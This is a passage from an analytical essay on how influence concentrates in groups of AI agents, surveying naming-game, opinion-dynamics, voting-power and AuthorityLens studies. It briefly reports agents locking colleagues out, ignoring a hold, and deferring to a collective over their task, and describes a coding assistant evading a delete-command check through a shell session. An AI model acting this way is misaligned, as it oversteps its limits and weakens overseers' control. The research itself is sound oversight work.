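Wording can also hide a behaviour. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an attempt to test whether a simulated company would drift into misleading accounts of its own problems. Some early versions told the agents to read carefully and correct outdated explanations, so they mainly tested whether the agents followed instructions. Other attempts were spoiled by a memo visible to all the agents, which made the company behave like a group editing a single note. Similarly, when no agent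 takes charge in an experiment, the reason may be that an instruction or a shared document removed the need for anyone to do so.

Imitation is harder to rule out, because models learn from so much writing about human organisations. In the group chat, one agent told another to finish the payment system "by Thursday", although nobody in the chat could write software and the whole conversation lasted 11 rounds. An agent also confirmed it was free for a weekly meeting on Fridays at two. The agents were writing what people write when they plan a project, and project plans usually have someone who hands out the work. Ji and colleagues never mentioned Fei's theory to their villagers, but they accept that the models may have picked up such patterns in training.

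An agent that imitates a manager still coordinates the group if the others do what it asks, but knowing why agents take charge helps predict where they will do it next. If they are copying office life, they should hand out tasks in any setting that resembles an office, even when this is useless, and do it less when the wording changes. Agents that take charge to complete their task should do so wherever it helps, whatever the setting. None of these studies tests the two explanations against each other by changing the wording while keeping the incentives the same.

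The lockouts look more like pursuit of a task, because they removed a real obstacle. So does the July 2026 OpenAI incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes this incident as importantly multi-agent, along with two other recent cases, because OpenAI had not given its agents their roles or an intended way to communicate. In both the lockouts and the OpenAI incident, the agents could not finish as instructed on their own, and other agents were either in the way or useful. The legal leads could submit a document, even a poor one, without help, and many left their colleagues alone. Agents may therefore try to take control mainly when they cannot finish without it, but one experiment built to produce conflict and one unplanned incident are weak evidence for a general rule.

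## Why do agents follow one agent rather than another?

An agent that tries to take control needs the others to follow it, and they don't always. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, one agent respected a hold that many others were ignoring. Two studies from 2026 give the best measurements so far of whom agents follow. Both put agents that disagree in a group and record whose opinion the group adopts.

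### A disagreement about nothing

A more capable agent might win arguments because it is right more often. To rule this out, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, had agents choose between meaningless labels in a naming game, where agents talk in pairs and gradually settle on one name. A typical group had 24 agents, for example eight each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. These agents chose between three strings of letters, such as "fmhja". Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled every Opus memory with one string, every Sonnet memory with another and every Haiku memory with the third.

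In each interaction, software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker sees its own memory and the three permitted labels in random order, and names one of the labels. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one, while the speaker's memory doesn't change. The instructions don't mention a reward or a goal of agreeing, or reveal which models are taking part. An Opus agent therefore can't win other agents over by arguing well or having a good reputation.

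Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, using a large, medium and small model from each. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78% of the trials, compared with 33% expected by chance.

They also ran groups with two labels, in which 12 agents of a larger model met 12 of a smaller one. Chance would give the larger model half of these trials:

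| Larger model | Smaller model | Trials won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

The researchers swapped the labels between the models, so these trials come close to the counterfactual test for control. A label won 81% of the time if it started with Opus and 19% if it started with Haiku, a difference of 62 percentage points. This is the combined effect of 12 Opus agents, and one agent alone would presumably have much less effect.

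The advantage seems to come from a difference in ability rather than from the model family. Minegishi and colleagues found no clear leader when three models of similar size from different families shared a group. Gemma 4 won 39% of the trials, Qwen 2.5 won 36% and Qwen 3.5 won 25%.

### Amplifying the majority

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by what they call *assertion strength*, which measures how far an agent exaggerates the majority in its own memory. With two labels, if a share m of an agent's memory is one label, the agent names that label with probability

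x = m + w × m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

where w is the assertion strength. Suppose 60% of the memory is "fmhja". An agent with w = 0 says "fmhja" 60% of the time, so it repeats labels in the proportions it heard them. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with w = 2.52, says it 72% of the time, and the largest, with w = 3.44, says it 77% of the time. In all three families whose model sizes are public, w rises with size:

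| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

An agent shifts the group's mix of labels only to the extent that what it says differs from what it remembers. If it repeats labels in the proportions it heard them, the mix stays the same on average. Suppose half the agents run on the large Qwen 3.5 model and their memories are 60% label P, while the other half run on the small one and their memories are 60% label Q. The two labels are equally common in the group's memories, but the large model says P 74% of the time, while the small one says Q only 61% of the time and P the other 39%. The average listener therefore hears P about 56% of the time. Memories shift towards P, and every agent then amplifies that majority.

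The strong agents pick up other labels from the agents they meet, and if another label becomes the majority in their memories, they amplify it just as strongly as their own. The smallest model's label still won 7–9% of trials in these three families. High assertion strength thus helps an agent push a group towards a decision, and it favours the agent's own label mainly because the agent starts with a memory full of it.

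Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models have higher assertion strength (w) because they are better at picking up patterns from the text they are given. They estimated w from the same runs whose winners it is meant to explain, so its match with those winners doesn't show that it could predict the winner in a new group. Among models available only through their developers' services, the method couldn't distinguish the large models from the medium ones.

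Group size might also matter. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses "majority force", a similar measure for agents that see all their peers' opinions at once. GPT-4o had a much higher majority force than DeepSeek (about 7 against 1.9), yet it was the first to stop reaching consensus as groups grew. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o becoming worse at detecting a small majority in a long list.

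If all the agents run on one model, they have the same assertion strength, so chance decides which label wins. Assertion strength therefore can't explain why agent A came to lead four copies of itself on the booking website, or why PHASEONE[big] stood out in a group where about 95% of the agents shared a model.

### Stubbornness and influence weights

Copies of one model can still differ in how sure they are of an answer. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied groups of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. They described the discussions with a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people influence each other. Each agent's opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and in every round it changes as follows:

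bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion after round t.
- sᵢ is its starting opinion, before it has heard anyone.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1, which sets how strongly its starting opinion keeps pulling it back.
- αᵢ, also from 0 to 1, is how much of the remaining weight it gives to its own latest opinion instead of the other agents' opinions.
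- wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention to others that goes to agent j. These shares add up to 1.

The opinions eventually settle if at least one agent is stubborn and every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets this out for a slightly simpler version of the model. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's *influence weight* is how much its starting opinion counts in the final opinion of the whole group, and the agents' weights add up to 1.

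For any group, one can calculate the weights with matrices. Let Γ and Λ be diagonal matrices of the γ and α values, W the table of attention shares and I the identity matrix. With H = (I − Γ)(Λ + (I − Λ)W), the matrix

M = (I − H)⁻¹Γ

shows how much each agent's final opinion owes to each starting opinion. Agent j's influence weight is the average of column j.

Suppose the five coding agents are choosing between two database libraries. A starts out 90% sure that the first is better, and B, C, D and E each give it only a 20% chance. A's stubbornness is 0.5 and everyone else's is 0.1. Each agent listens equally to the other four, and α is 0 to keep the sums short. In the first round, A moves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Each of the others moves to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 ≈ 0.36. The discussion then continues like this:

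| Round | A's belief in the first library | Belief of B, C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 36% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 7 | 70% | 51% |
| Eventually | 74% | 57% |

To find A's influence weight, set A's starting opinion to 1 and the others' to 0. Once the opinions settle, A's opinion a and the others' opinion b satisfy

a = 0.5 + 0.5b and b = 0.9 × (a + 3b)/4

so a ≈ 0.76 and b ≈ 0.53. The average over the five agents is (0.76 + 4 × 0.53)/5 ≈ 0.58. A's starting opinion therefore counts for 58% of the result and each of the others' for about 11%. If all five were equally stubborn, each would count for 20%.

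The other four agents all disagreed with agent A at first. They eventually agreed with it, but only because the discussion went on long enough. After five rounds, they would still have chosen the second library.

An agent's influence depends on how stubborn it is relative to the rest of the group. If B, C, D and E were not stubborn at all, even a slightly stubborn A would eventually have an influence weight of 100%.

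### Confidence, and confidence in the wrong answer

Bause and colleagues fitted this equation to discussions of questions from three standard tests, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen models. The groups usually agreed in the end, and a few agents had most of the influence. The best predictor of an agent's influence was its confidence, measured by how concentrated its starting probabilities were on one answer. Confidence relative to the other agents predicted influence better than confidence alone. Using confidence and other features, such as the agent's role, a statistical model identified the most influential of the five agents about 90% of the time.

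Agents also kept their first answer more often when it matched the majority's. Among those that disagreed with the majority, the less confident agents were more likely to switch. The researchers told some agents to play a role, such as a doctor or a careless student, and these roles changed how much influence an agent had. The other agents may therefore respond to how confident an agent sounds as well as to how confident it is.

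The most stubborn agents also had the most influence, partly because the formula for the influence weight includes stubbornness. The link between confidence and influence is more informative, because the researchers measured confidence before the discussion began.

The equation does not take into account which agent is right, so in the library example A counts for 58% whether the first library is better or worse. Bause and colleagues show a case in which most agents started with a wrong answer and the most confident agent convinced them of the right one. The same process can make agents abandon a right answer if the most confident agent is wrong.

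The analysis by Bause and colleagues also shows how reliably confidence has to identify the expert. Suppose each of five agents is an expert on a different fifth of the questions. An agent gives the right answer a probability of 90% on questions in its own fifth, and gives each of the four possible answers 25% on the rest. Averaging all five agents gives the right answer only 38%, compared with 90% from following the expert. By the squared-error score that Bause and colleagues use, following the most confident agent beats averaging if that agent is a non-expert less than 68% of the time. The limit is this high because the non-experts are only guessing. If the agent followed by mistake is instead 90% sure of a wrong answer, the limit falls to about 30%.

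*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that shares two authors with Bause and colleagues' paper, also supports the equation. When fitted to the early rounds of agents' discussions, the equation predicted later rounds well. But it can't describe every group, because it keeps all opinions within the range of the starting ones. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), groups of three agents diagnosed diseases, and in some groups belief in the correct diagnosis rose above every agent's starting level. Adding a hidden pull towards what each agent already believed made predictions of new discussions much better for Llama-3.1-70B, but worse for gpt-oss-20b.

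Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found a more basic problem in eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. When two agents' opinions clearly differed, one agent moved away from the other's opinion in 5–24% of exchanges, depending on the model, which no set of positive weights can produce. An influence weight is therefore a useful summary for models that the equation fits, but the fit needs checking for each new model.

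### How many stubborn agents does it take?

An agent with a stubbornness of 1 never changes its opinion. Researchers call a small number of such agents a *committed minority*, and measure what share of the group they must make up to overturn something the rest have already agreed on. In a simple mathematical version of the naming game, the threshold is about 10%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment by Centola and colleagues, who tested groups of people by adding bots that insisted on a new name, and found a threshold of about 25%.

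*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran a similar test with AI agents. The agents played in pairs, each naming one of two letters, and gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. After a group had agreed on one letter for a long time, the researchers added agents that always named the other. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured thresholds for many pairs of names in both directions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could talk only to their neighbours in a network.

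| Group | Share of committed agents needed |
|---|---|
| Simple mathematical model | About 10% |
| People | About 25% |
| AI agents (Ashery and colleagues) | 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name |
| AI agents on a DeepSeek model (Flint and colleagues) | 3% for one change of name, over 63% for the reverse |
| AI agents in an uneven network (Passaro and colleagues) | Median of 3% in the best-connected positions, 16% in random ones, 35% in the least connected |

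The 2% came from a group of 48 agents, so a single committed agent was enough, whereas 67% is a majority. Ashery and colleagues attribute the range to the agents' preferences, since a given model drops some names much more easily than others. In one of their groups, the agents abandoned the weaker name even though no committed agents were present.

The same agents can have complete control over a group's choice of name or none, depending on which name the group has already agreed on. Suppose a tenth of the agents in the DeepSeek group are committed. If the group starts on the name it drops easily, those agents decide whether it changes, so their control over the outcome is 1. If it starts on the other name, it keeps that name whatever they want, and their control is 0.

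Stubborn agents can also prevent agreement without bringing the others round to their answer. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents that discussed factual claims, with up to 10% of them fixed on the true answer. These agents moved the group's average belief by at most 0.15, but the share of groups that reached agreement fell from 100% to 0% with a Llama model and from 91% to 10% with a Mistral one. Agents are probably more likely to follow a stubborn agent in the naming games, because those games reward them for matching each other or at least tell them that they are naming the same thing. In a discussion of facts, a stubborn agent may be able to block a decision more easily than it can move the group to its own answer.

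### Prevailing without persuading

These studies all measure whose opinion prevails, but the researchers' software controlled who spoke to whom, which options were available and when the discussion ended. In a working group, an agent can gain that control through ordinary procedural moves, and then it may not need to persuade anyone.

Influence weights capture some of this. In the example of the five coding agents, A's influence weight is 20% if all five are equally stubborn (every γ is 0.1) and hear each other equally. It rises to 48% if B, C, D and E hear only A, while A listens to all of them but passes on only its own opinion. A gains this influence by being the group's only relay, without becoming more confident or convincing.

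Other kinds of control don't appear in the influence weights. When A chose the order of votes on three payment providers, its influence weight was zero because it had no vote and changed nobody's preferences, but the order it chose could decide the winner. A could also stop D's search function from going live by withholding its tick, even if B, C, D and E all wanted it live.

Conversely, an agent may convince everyone that a library is faster and still have no say in what the group does next. A high influence weight is therefore evidence that the agent persuaded the others. Whether it also controls the group depends on who makes the decisions that follow.

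### Other reasons to comply

An agent can also go along with another without believing the other is right. One likely reason is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) traces models' excessive agreement, or sycophancy, to training that rewards it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests the same training as one possible reason agents concede too early in negotiations. Yielding can be useful, since an agent that never yields can't adopt a correct answer from another.

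Agents may also comply to save effort. People in large teams often try less hard because they expect others to do the work, and *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) looks for similar "cognitive loafing" in models. The models in its tests didn't exchange live messages, so the results show how a model behaves when it expects to have teammates, not how a working group behaves. Aghion and Tirole's economic model gives a more ordinary reason for the same behaviour: checking a proposal takes longer than accepting it.

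Saving effort can't explain every case. In the July 2026 incident, KAM1196A decided to "obey collective" and run an experiment it expected to ruin its own task. It seems more likely that KAM1196A did this because it had been trained to defer, or because it mistakenly believed the task was already lost.

These motives could all lead B to wait for A's tick on the booking website. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing one condition at a time. If B waits to save effort, it should start checking changes itself once a quick automatic test makes that easy. If B waits because A's checks prevent broken merges, it should stop waiting when A's ticks no longer predict which merges are safe. If training has made B deferential, it may keep waiting in both cases.

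## How can concentration of influence be measured?

Whether B waits for A's approval out of caution, deference or a wish to save effort, the company that owns the booking website needs to know how much now depends on A. It can count A's messages in seconds, but those messages may have had no effect. It has to run the project again to find out what the group would have done if A had wanted something else. Several measures fall between these two, and those that come closer to measuring control usually need more data or stronger assumptions.

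### Shares of messages and assignments

The simplest measure is each agent's share of an activity, such as sending messages or handing out tasks. To summarise the shares in one number, economists square them and add them up. *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, a review by Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), describes the result as a simple overall view of how far a few large actors dominate. For n agents with shares p₁ to pₙ, the concentration index is

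C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The index C is 1 if one agent does everything and 1/n if all n agents do the same amount. Its inverse, 1/C, is the number of equally active agents that would produce the same index.

Suppose the five agents issue 40 assignments in a day. If each issues 8, every share is 0.2 and the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If agent A issues 24 and the others issue 4 each, the index is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. Assignments are then as concentrated as they would be in a group of 1/0.40 = 2.5 equally active agents.

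Several studies of AI agents use the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a decentralised AI network, gives the formula

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the amount agent i has or does and x̄ is the average. In the example with 24 assignments from A, G also happens to be 0.40. The two measures differ once some agents are idle. If five more agents join and issue nothing, the concentration index stays at 0.40 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.70. An engineer who starts a batch of spare agents could therefore push up the Gini coefficient without anyone gaining influence.

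The share of work done by the top few agents also depends on whether inactive agents are counted. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents do all the work, in equal amounts. The top tenth of active agents (2 agents) does 10% of the work, while the top tenth of all agents (10 agents) does 50%. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) calculated both versions for groups of 8 to 512 agents that shared one model and one prompt. In the largest groups, the top tenth of active agents did up to about a third of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share.

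That result needs confirmation, because some of the published figures are oddly regular. Venkatesh and Cui estimated how sharply bursts of activity become rarer as they get larger, for 16 combinations of task and activity in each of several kinds of network. The estimate is exactly 0.16 lower for a star of agents than for a chain in all 16 combinations, which is very unlikely for separate measurements.

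Calculating these figures requires only a log of who sent what and a rule for recognising an assignment. The figures don't reflect what agents do after receiving an assignment, so the index would still be 0.40 if B to E ignored all 24 of A's assignments.

### Reach in the delegation tree

A *delegation tree* is the record of who assigned work to whom, including work that agents passed on. An agent's *reach* is the share of the other agents that received work from it, directly or through others:

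reach of A = (other agents that received work originating with A) / (n − 1)

Suppose agent A assigns the whole refund feature to B. B keeps the confirmation email and assigns the cancellation form to C and the payment step to D. E works on something else. A's reach is 75%, because work traceable to A went to three of the four other agents, and B's is 50%. A count of assignments would instead rank B higher, because B issued two of the three. Similarly, PHASEONE[big] issued only about 10% of assignments in the July 2026 incident, but work traceable to it had reached 9 of 30 sampled agents (30%).

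Calculating reach requires knowing which earlier assignment led to each new one. A list of who has assigned work to whom isn't enough. If B gave D a job on Monday and A gave B an unrelated job on Tuesday, the list contains a path from A to B to D, although nothing from A reached D.

Economists have traced control through chains of company ownership in much the same way. Abeltino and colleagues cite an analysis in which 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, accounted for nearly 80% of the revenue of transnational corporations when indirect holdings were included. These methods usually give less weight to longer chains. If each step after the first halves A's influence, A's weighted reach in the refund example is (1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 50%. Nobody knows how much influence an agent actually loses at each step, and the amount probably varies a lot, since B may pass on A's instructions word for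 word or drop the rule about refunds over $500.

The closest large-scale measurement is Venkatesh and Cui's count of *delegation cascades*, the trees of subtasks that result from one delegation. Of 342,300 cascades, about 27% contained at least five steps, and the largest contained 118. But they counted steps rather than agents, so two agents passing work back and forth could produce a large cascade.

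Reach also includes C even if C was about to write the cancellation form anyway.

### Position between other agents

An agent that relays messages may have influence without assigning anything. The sociologist Linton Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, distinguished three ideas of what makes someone central in a network. (He is not the Freeman who wrote about structureless groups.) The one closest to gatekeeping is *betweenness*, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, gives this version for links that have a direction:

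betweenness of v = Σ σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ, divided by (n − 1)(n − 2)

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from agent s to agent t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. The sum covers every ordered pair of agents other than v.

Suppose B, C, D and E can exchange messages only through A. They form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of sender and receiver, and A lies on the route for all of them, so its betweenness is 12/12 = 1. If D and E open a direct two-way channel, A's betweenness falls to 10/12 ≈ 0.83. If everyone can message everyone directly, it falls to 0.

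The calculation needs a map of which agents can or do send messages to each other, but not the messages themselves. *MESA* (2026) applies a version of it to the channels between agents and also identifies channels with no alternative route. Neither step requires running a model, so designers could look for likely gatekeepers before switching the system on.

Betweenness is misleading when agents share a board. Every agent can read every post, so a map of possible contacts links all five agents directly and gives A a score of 0, even though B to E may be reading only A's summaries. If the software records which agents opened which posts, a map based on those records would be more informative.

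*Betweenness Centrality* points out that the formula also assumes that every pair of agents communicates equally often and that messages take the shortest route. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a working group. Abeltino and colleagues describe variants that include longer routes, but one of the most informative is slow to calculate for large networks.

Even a betweenness score of 1 shows only that an agent has an opportunity to influence others. An agent that forwards every report unchanged has the same score as one that leaves out the speed gain of D's search function. Central positions don't always give people power either, and in some bargaining experiments the most central participants did not get the best deals.

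Position seems to matter among AI agents, since stubborn agents overturned conventions most easily from well-connected positions. Passaro and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this without hijacking any agent or altering any message. But they ranked positions by number of connections, not by betweenness. An agent with only two connections can have high betweenness if it is the only link between two halves of a group.

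Measures of concentration also depend on which interactions count as links. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* calculates betweenness and other scores from instances of an agent naming the next speaker or mentioning another agent in its text. Naming the next speaker is a small act of control because it hands over a turn, whereas a mention may be a complaint. Influence weights, like those Bause and colleagues estimated, measure how far listeners change their minds, but not who decides what happens afterwards.

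### Decisions that wait for one agent

Gatekeeping appears more directly in the decisions themselves. An agent's approval share is

approval share of A = (decisions that went ahead, or stopped, only after A's verdict) / (all decisions)

Suppose the group finishes 50 changes in a week. Of these, 45 wait for A's tick before merging, and five merge without it. A's approval share is 45/50 = 90%, even if A writes only ticks and so has a small share of the text on the board.

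A similar measure exists for human groups. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) separately counts how often a group consults each member and how much it consults anyone at all. The distinction matters because a Gini coefficient describes only inequality. If the five agents consult A on one decision out of 50 and nobody on the rest, the coefficient is the same as if they consulted A on all 50. Dividing the number of decisions on which they consult each agent by the total number of decisions distinguishes these cases.

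The company needs to know when each change was ready, when A ticked it and when its author merged it. Even then, a merge that follows a tick might have happened without it. If finished changes piled up whenever A was busy with a long task, that would be stronger evidence that merges depend on A's tick.

A can have a high approval share but very little control. If A approves every change that passes the automatic tests, the test results determine the outcome, and any other agent could give the approvals. To measure A's control, the company would have to look at cases where A's verdict differs from the test results. A low share of rejections isn't reassuring either, because changes that B to E no longer bother to write aren't counted as either submissions or rejections.

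### Voting power

When a group has an explicit rule for making decisions, one can calculate how often each agent could change the result. Lionel Penrose devised a measure of this in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to criticise a county board in New York. Banzhaf calculated that three of the board's six members could never change the result of a vote, though one of them held 3 of the 30 votes.

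An agent is *critical* to a winning group of voters if the proposal would fail without it. If agent i is critical in ηᵢ winning groups, its Banzhaf share is

ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Suppose a change to the website needs votes from any three of the five agents. An agent is critical only when exactly two of the other four vote yes, which can happen in six ways. Each agent therefore has 6 of the 30 critical positions across all five agents, or 20%.

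Now the group also requires that the three include A. The winning groups consist of A and at least two of the other four agents. There are 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of them, and A is critical in all 11. B is critical only in the three groups made up of A, B and one other agent, and the same goes for C, D and E. There are 11 + 4 × 3 = 23 critical positions in total, so A's share is 11/23 ≈ 48% and each of the others has 3/23 ≈ 13%.

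Each of the five agents could still send 8 messages a day. The concentration index for messages would then be 0.20 under both rules, so message counts would not show that A had become a gatekeeper.

Voting power also connects to the test of control used for the database libraries. Dividing A's 11 critical positions by the 16 possible combinations of votes among the other four, instead of by all critical positions, gives 11/16 ≈ 0.69. If the other four vote at random, this is the probability that a change passes when A votes yes minus the probability that it passes when A votes no, which measures A's control over the result.

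Agents rarely vote at random, though, and copies of one model often agree. Suppose instead that B, C, D and E each independently vote yes nine times out of ten:

| Rule | A's Banzhaf share | A's control if the others vote yes half the time | A's control if they vote yes nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | 20% | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Three of the five, including A | 48% | 0.69 | 0.996 |

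In a group that mostly agrees, an ordinary vote almost never changes the result, while a veto almost always can. The Banzhaf share depends only on the voting rule, so it stays the same however often the agents agree. The choice of index also affects the figures. In the Shapley–Shubik index, agents vote yes one after another in random order, and an agent's share is the proportion of orders in which its vote completes the winning group. Under the second rule, A completes the group whenever it votes third, fourth or fifth, which gives it 60%. Abeltino and colleagues list such disagreements between indices among the main weaknesses of voting indices.

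A more serious problem for agents is that the real rule may be unwritten, as it is for A's tick. An index based on the official rule would give all five agents the same score.

### AuthorityLens: who has to take part?

Even official rules can be hard to work out when software offers many routes to the same result, because a setting may block one route and leave others open. AuthorityLens (Chen et al., September 2026) compares what a system's settings appear to allow with what its participants can actually do.

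The method starts with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, the researchers find the smallest sufficient sets of participants, in which every member is needed. Participants include agents, automated reviewers and human users. From these sets they calculate three figures:

- *System authority* is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
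- *Authority separation* is the average number of participants those outcomes require, taking the smallest set for each.
- *Principal authority* is a score for each participant. For each outcome, the participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest set in which it is needed, or 0 if it is never needed. The score is the average over all listed outcomes.

In the "Ask for approval" mode of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for instance, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 listed outcomes on its own and another 279 with the user's approval. Its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 ≈ 0.76, and the user's is (279/2)/599 ≈ 0.23. In Full Access mode, the assistant's score is 1.

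Google's Gemini CLI shows what a reviewer adds. Three of its modes make the same 552 outcomes possible but ask the user for confirmation to very different degrees. Each can also run with a second model that reviews actions:

| Gemini CLI mode | Possible outcomes that need the user | Average participants required | The same with the model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 473 of 552 | 1.86 | 2.84 |
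| Auto-edit | 382 of 552 | 1.69 | 2.67 |
| Yolo | 7 of 552 | 1.01 | 1.99 |

With the reviewer, almost every outcome needs one more participant, though all remain possible. Gemini's Plan mode, by contrast, removes access to the command line, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. OpenCode's Plan mode, which leaves the command line open, had no such effect.

Adding agents often gave no extra protection. A Codex assistant can start child assistants, each with the same score as its parent. In OpenCode, an agent meant only for exploring code could bring about every outcome that the main agent could, and both scored 0.90. Chen and colleagues call this *replication*, because each new agent holds the same power independently. They contrast it with *separation*, where a new agent has to agree before anything happens. For example, when the model reviewer is added to Gemini's Yolo mode, the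 assistant's score falls from 0.92 to 0.47 and the reviewer scores 0.45.

Replication doesn't reduce anyone's AuthorityLens score, so the scores don't add up to a fixed total. If A can merge alone, or B and C can merge together, AuthorityLens gives A a score of 1 and B and C ½ each. A Shapley index divides a total of 1 among them, giving A ⅔ and B and C ⅙ each. Using AuthorityLens scores as shares in the concentration index would therefore be a mistake.

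The researchers also found ways around some controls. Codex checks certain delete commands before running them, but an assistant could first open a command-line session and then send the command through it without a second check. This let the assistant delete files inside the project folder without review. A separate barrier still blocked deletions outside the folder.

The results depend on finding every route, because a missed one could mean that more outcomes are possible, and fewer participants required, than reported. The method also counts all 599 outcomes equally and gives a careless reviewer as much credit as a careful one. Chen and colleagues note that people approve most of the permission requests they see, so a user with a substantial score may be deciding very little.

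Even a complete search would miss A's tick, because AuthorityLens detects only gates in the software, and the tick is a gate only because the other agents respect it.

### Running the work without the agent

To measure an agent's effect on what the group does, an engineer can remove it and run the work again:

effect of A = U(run with A) − U(run without A)

where U scores the result. The engineer can also replay from a chosen point instead of starting over. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or change one step and rerun only what follows.

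*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested removing one agent at a time as a way to measure influence, using teams of four to six agents running on GPT-5.4. The tasks included office work, programming and planning in Minecraft. The paper compared the results with Shapley values, which average the difference an agent makes across all possible teams. For five agents, removal requires testing six line-ups, including the full team, while Shapley values require testing all 32 possible teams. The two methods usually ranked the agents similarly, and removal used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

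The measures gave different results when agents could stand in for each other. On the office tasks, two agents both handled customer records and email. Removing either one made almost no difference, because the other did the work. Likewise, a test that removes one agent at a time would show that agent B doesn't matter if agent C can do everything B does.

Removing a coordinator causes the opposite problem, since a team may not run without one. The drop in performance then shows that the team needs a coordinator, but not that the coordinator's choices matter. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes the related point that deleting an agent also changes the input to every agent that reads its messages.

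Replacing an agent's model, instead of removing the agent, keeps its role filled. Lu and colleagues replaced the model of one agent at a time and kept the instructions and tools the same. They scored how evenly importance was spread across the agents, where 1 means that all agents matter equally. In Minecraft teams with an orchestrator, the score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models. Much of the orchestrator's importance therefore came from its position, which another model could fill.

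An agent's measured influence also depends on what U measures. In a medical team, replacing the model behind the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than replacing any other agent did. On the booking website, customers can make bookings whichever database library the group adopts. If U is the number of working features, A's measured effect would be zero even if A chose the library every time.

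To measure control, the best replacement for A is therefore a copy of A with different preferences, and the best U is the decision in question. The removal test then becomes the comparison of preferences that defines control. Lu and colleagues changed models and improved instructions but didn't give agents opposing preferences.

An agent can also influence a system mainly by judging other agents' work. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure the contributions of agents that bid for tasks and vote on each other's plans. The largest agent contributed through its votes while smaller, cheaper agents carried out tasks, so counting finished tasks would have understated its contribution.

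### What reruns cost

Agents don't behave identically each time, so one rerun is not enough. In the example of the database libraries, where A's control came to 0.8, ten runs with each preference give a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.26. If A's true control were 0.2, the margin would be about 0.43, too wide to distinguish A's control from zero. A hundred runs with each preference would reduce that margin to about 0.14.

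Two hundred runs are practical with five agents and a short task. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to produce its proof, so even 20 reruns, one after another, would take 24 days.

Showing a language model the record and asking what would have happened without A would take much less computation than actually removing A. Lu and colleagues tried this with several models. On the Minecraft tasks, the predictions used about a fifth of the tokens that removal did, but 30–52% of them were wrong, mostly because the models predicted success where the team actually failed. GPT-5.4 was no more reliable than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

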